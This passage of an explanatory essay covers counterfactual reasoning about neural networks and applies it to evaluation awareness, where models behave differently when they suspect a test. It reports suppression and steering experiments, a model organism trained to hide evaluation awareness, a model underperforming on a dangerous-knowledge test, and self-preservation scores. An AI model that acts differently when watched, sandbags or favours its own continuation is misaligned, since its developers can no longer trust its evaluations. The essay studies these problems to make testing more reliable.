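Y = max(0, K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4 − X1).

(The new network makes mistakes on the task, but that doesn't matter here.)

| Run | Input | H1 | K1 | K3 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| H1 overwritten | (0,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | not the same |
| Input changed so that H1 is 1 | (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |

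Transformers have many such paths because each token's vector enters the residual stream at the start and later layers only add to it. If a researcher replaces the whole stream at every position with its values from another input, nothing bypasses the patch, so the readings give the same answer about the next token.

Backtracking also needs a rule for choosing the other input. Four inputs make H1 equal to 1, and in the original network two of them give "same" and two give "not the same". Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution over the alternative starting conditions, which would normally favour small changes. Suppose we weight each input by e⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of digits that differ from the actual input. The probability of "not the same" is then

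(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) / (e⁻¹ + 2e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.61.

If we consider only the closest input, it is 1. For a language model, we would need a measure of distance between prompts, and the network doesn't define one.

Some suppositions have no backtracking answer because no input produces the supposed activations. For example, no input makes H1 and H2 both 1, although overwriting them with 1 gives a definite output. A counterfactual about such activations therefore has to be about an intervention.

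Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that backtracking answers depend only on the values that each starting condition produces, not on which variables cause which. Suppose a neuron stores a copy of some feature, but no later unit takes that neuron as input. Under backtracking, if the neuron's value had been different, the network's input would have been different, and so might the output, even though overwriting the neuron wouldn't change the output. A backtracking counterfactual can therefore be true of an activation that the network never uses, much as a probe can decode a feature from one.

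They don't regard either reading as the correct one. Backtracking suits diagnosis, such as working out how a prompt must have differed for the model to have refused it. In experiments they cite, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and most didn't when asked about its effects.

We can also start from an outcome and ask which change would have produced it. Joshi and colleagues ask which change to an activation would have made a model refuse a prompt that got around its safeguards. Such questions usually have many answers. On (0,0,0,0), for example, setting any one of H1, H2, H3 or H4 to 1 changes the small network's answer to "not the same".

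### Had the model not suspected a test

Developers test models before release, but the results can mislead them if a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A reasoning model may write that the user is probably testing it, but even when it doesn't, its activations can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Developers therefore want to know whether a model would have behaved the same way if it had not suspected a test.

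In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent its suspicion that it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked more closely at how such an intervention works in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They ranked its neurons by how much their activations differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same chains of thought. They then fixed up to 30,000 of its roughly 1.8 million MLP neurons at their averages from the other sentences, a form of mean ablation. For comparison, they fixed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

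On about 400 questions from a benchmark of harmful requests, the model mentioned no test either with or without the intervention. It refused 56.5% of these questions normally and 46.4% with the 30,000 neurons fixed, compared with 54.5% with random neurons fixed. The intervention can't have caused this drop by removing mentions of tests, because the model made none on these questions even without it.

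But the drop doesn't have to come from weaker suspicion. Some of these neurons also write along a direction in the residual stream that promotes refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention while keeping each layer's output along that direction as it was:

new output = old output + (change − the part of the change along the refusal direction).

With 10,000 neurons fixed, the results on the full benchmark were:

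| Condition | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.7% |
| Neurons fixed | 54.0% |
| Neurons fixed, refusal component kept | 57.3% |

Keeping the refusal component restored 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points. Across interventions on 5,000 to 20,000 neurons, the researchers attribute 48–57% of the decrease to this component and 4–10% to the missing text. The remaining 39–47% could come from weaker unspoken suspicion or from other internal changes. These shares are imprecise. For 10,000 neurons, the estimated remainder is 39%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 62%.

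Whether we should include the refusal component in the answer depends on what we count as the suspicion. If the suspicion is the activity of these neurons, we should include it, because writing along the refusal direction is one way suspicion affects behaviour. If the neurons carry two separate signals, the refusal component is a side effect of the intervention and we should leave it out. The neurons have the same outgoing weights on both descriptions, so we can't use the experiment to choose between them.

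### What a suppression experiment has to get right

To show how a model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected that its user was fake, an intervention has to remove that suspicion without affecting the behaviour in any other way. It also has to leave the network in a state that the later layers process normally. We must also specify what replaces the suspicion, since a model that represents its user as real may behave differently from one that doesn't represent whether the user is real.

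It is hard to check that a model no longer suspects it is being evaluated, because what it writes is a poor guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

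Probes aren't a reliable check either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of six models. But the probe's score for a prompt had a correlation of less than 0.19 with how strongly the model's reply expressed awareness of a test. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, fixing the 30,000 selected neurons lowered a probe's score on the prompts by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore not depend on which neurons were fixed.

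Donnelly and colleagues built a model for testing such methods. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They used three kinds of method to try to predict the sign from earlier activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks. These methods are too weak to determine in a particular case whether an intervention has removed the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated.

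Side effects are just as hard to exclude. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking away from evaluation awareness, and the model's self-preservation score fell from 33.2% to 22.4%. Steering in the opposite direction also lowered the score, to 27.0%. The results varied a lot, so we can't conclude much from either figure, but the drop in both cases suggests that steering disrupted the model generally rather than acting through evaluation awareness.

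Feng and colleagues found a similar result on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Steering lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, and holding 10,000 neurons fixed lowered them to 22.3%. Steering lowered mentions of tests from 14.0% to 11.0%, while holding the neurons fixed lowered them to 1.5%. The two interventions had almost the same effect on refusals despite very different effects on how often the model mentioned tests.

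The supposition may also cover more than one kind of suspicion. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that a prompt is testing its abilities from a belief that the prompt is testing its safety, and links the first to compliance. Suppressing both at once could raise refusals on some prompts and lower them on others, which the average refusal rate would not show.

A researcher has to choose an intervention before looking at the behaviour of interest. Responding to these problems by strengthening the intervention until the behaviour changes, and then taking the change as proof that the suspicion has gone, would be as circular as Sofia's reasoning in Jørgensen and colleagues' dialogue.

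### Changing the prompt instead

Developers can also make a test more realistic, or tell the model that it isn't being tested. Both change the input but not the network's equations. Making the test more realistic corresponds to the backtracking reading, in which the model would not have suspected a test because the prompt would have contained no signs of one.

Prompts can have a much larger effect than steering. The table shows how often Donnelly and colleagues' model printed the section sign on two sets of exam-style questions and one set of harmful requests.

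| Condition | MMLU (exam) | BBH (reasoning) | HarmBench (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about evaluation | 99.7% | 63.2% | 5.0% |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Told that this is deployment | 98.3% | 61.0% | 3.3% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 37.9% | 0.2% |

Donnelly and colleagues explain the weak effect of mentioning deployment by noting that someone can still evaluate a deployed model. Denying that there is an evaluation has a strong effect, which is harder to interpret. The model had learned a rule about when to print the sign, so the denial may change whether it prints the sign without removing what it infers from an exam question.

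*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found that a short addition to the prompt was more effective than steering, in a study of a model that underperformed on a test of dangerous knowledge. The paper warns that such an addition could make a realistic scenario seem more artificial, and that a capable model with something to hide might ignore it.

Removing the signs of a test avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues used a benchmark that can present each task with eight such cues or none. QwQ-32B recognised a safety test in its reasoning in 18.7% of runs with the cues and 1.0% without them. With the cues present, fixing 1,000 neurons lowered the rate to 2.7%, and fixing 30,000 lowered it to 0.3%. They didn't fix random neurons as a control here.

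Making a prompt more realistic keeps the network in a state that an input produces, but the changes may affect behaviour directly. If an obviously invented company is replaced with a real one, the prompt may seem less like a test, but the request may also seem more harmful because it now has a real victim. This second effect corresponds to the direct path in the small network, where the input affects the output without going through the activation in question.

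Realistic prompts are better for predicting how a model will behave after release, because nobody overwrites activations in ordinary use. Finding out whether the suspicion itself changed the behaviour on a given prompt requires an intervention on the activations. If both methods change the behaviour by a similar amount, the result is more convincing, because they have different side effects.

Most of these experiments compare rates across many runs. To say whether one particular refusal would have happened without the suspicion, we would also have to reuse the same random draws the sampler made in that run.

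### Had the model been trained differently

The SCM of a forward pass treats the weights as constants, so we can't use it to work out how different training data would have changed them. Ravfogel and colleagues include the weights among the variables of their model, but its only exogenous variables are the sampler's noise, so it doesn't represent how the weights depend on training data.

The same two readings apply to the question of what GPT2-XL would write if it placed the Louvre in Rome. Ravfogel and colleagues overwrote weights to make the model place it there. If developers had instead trained the model on texts that place the Louvre in Rome, it would also have learned whatever else those texts contain.

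A causal model of training needs an equation for each step. In the simplest method, gradient descent, it is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error on the current batch.

The exogenous variables are the starting weights, the training texts, their order, and settings such as the learning rate. A program carries out every step of training, so a developer who saved these could change one text and run the training again. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the result is definite, but answering each such question requires a whole training run.

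The counterfactual "had this document not been in the training data" is incomplete. The developer could leave a gap in the batch, put another document there, or move every later document forward by one place. Each choice could lead to different final weights.

The effect of a document also depends on when it appears in training. For instance, a network might have one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. The examples are 4, 0 and 2, and we want to know the effect of the 4.

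| Order | Final weight | Final weight without the 4 | Effect of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 4, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The effect averages 1 but ranges from 0.5 to 1.75. If we trained one network on 4, 2, 0 and another on 0, 2, both weights would end at 1, and we might conclude that the 4 had no effect.

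A random seed usually determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. If researchers retrain a network without a particular document and also change the seed, they can't tell which change caused a difference between the two networks. Retraining with the same seed shows the effect of removing the document from that run, but the effect may differ with another seed. To find the typical effect, researchers have to train several networks with the document and several without it, then compare the difference between the group averages with the variation within each group.

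Influence functions require less computation than retraining. They use gradients and the curvature of the training error to estimate how an output would change if one example had counted slightly less. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the output changes in proportion to the example's weight. Large networks often haven't reached a minimum, and the change may not be proportional when thousands of documents are removed. The estimate also applies only to the network that was trained, so it doesn't measure how the effect varies between seeds. Researchers can use it to choose which documents to test by retraining.

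We can answer some questions about training without retraining, because developers have saved the network at earlier stages. To find out how a model would have behaved had its training stopped before the last stage, we can run the version saved before that stage. Heidari and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models. The table shows how often the models' replies gave at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness.

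| Version | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After training on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The last stage raised the rate in both models, but the smaller model's rate stayed below its earlier peak. Feng and colleagues also found that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model mentioned tests much more often after the last stage, in which developers reward answers that a program can check. They suggest that the model may have learned to anticipate what evaluators reward. Testing the earlier versions can't confirm this, because it shows only what happens without the last stage. Someone would have to rerun that stage with different rewards and several seeds.
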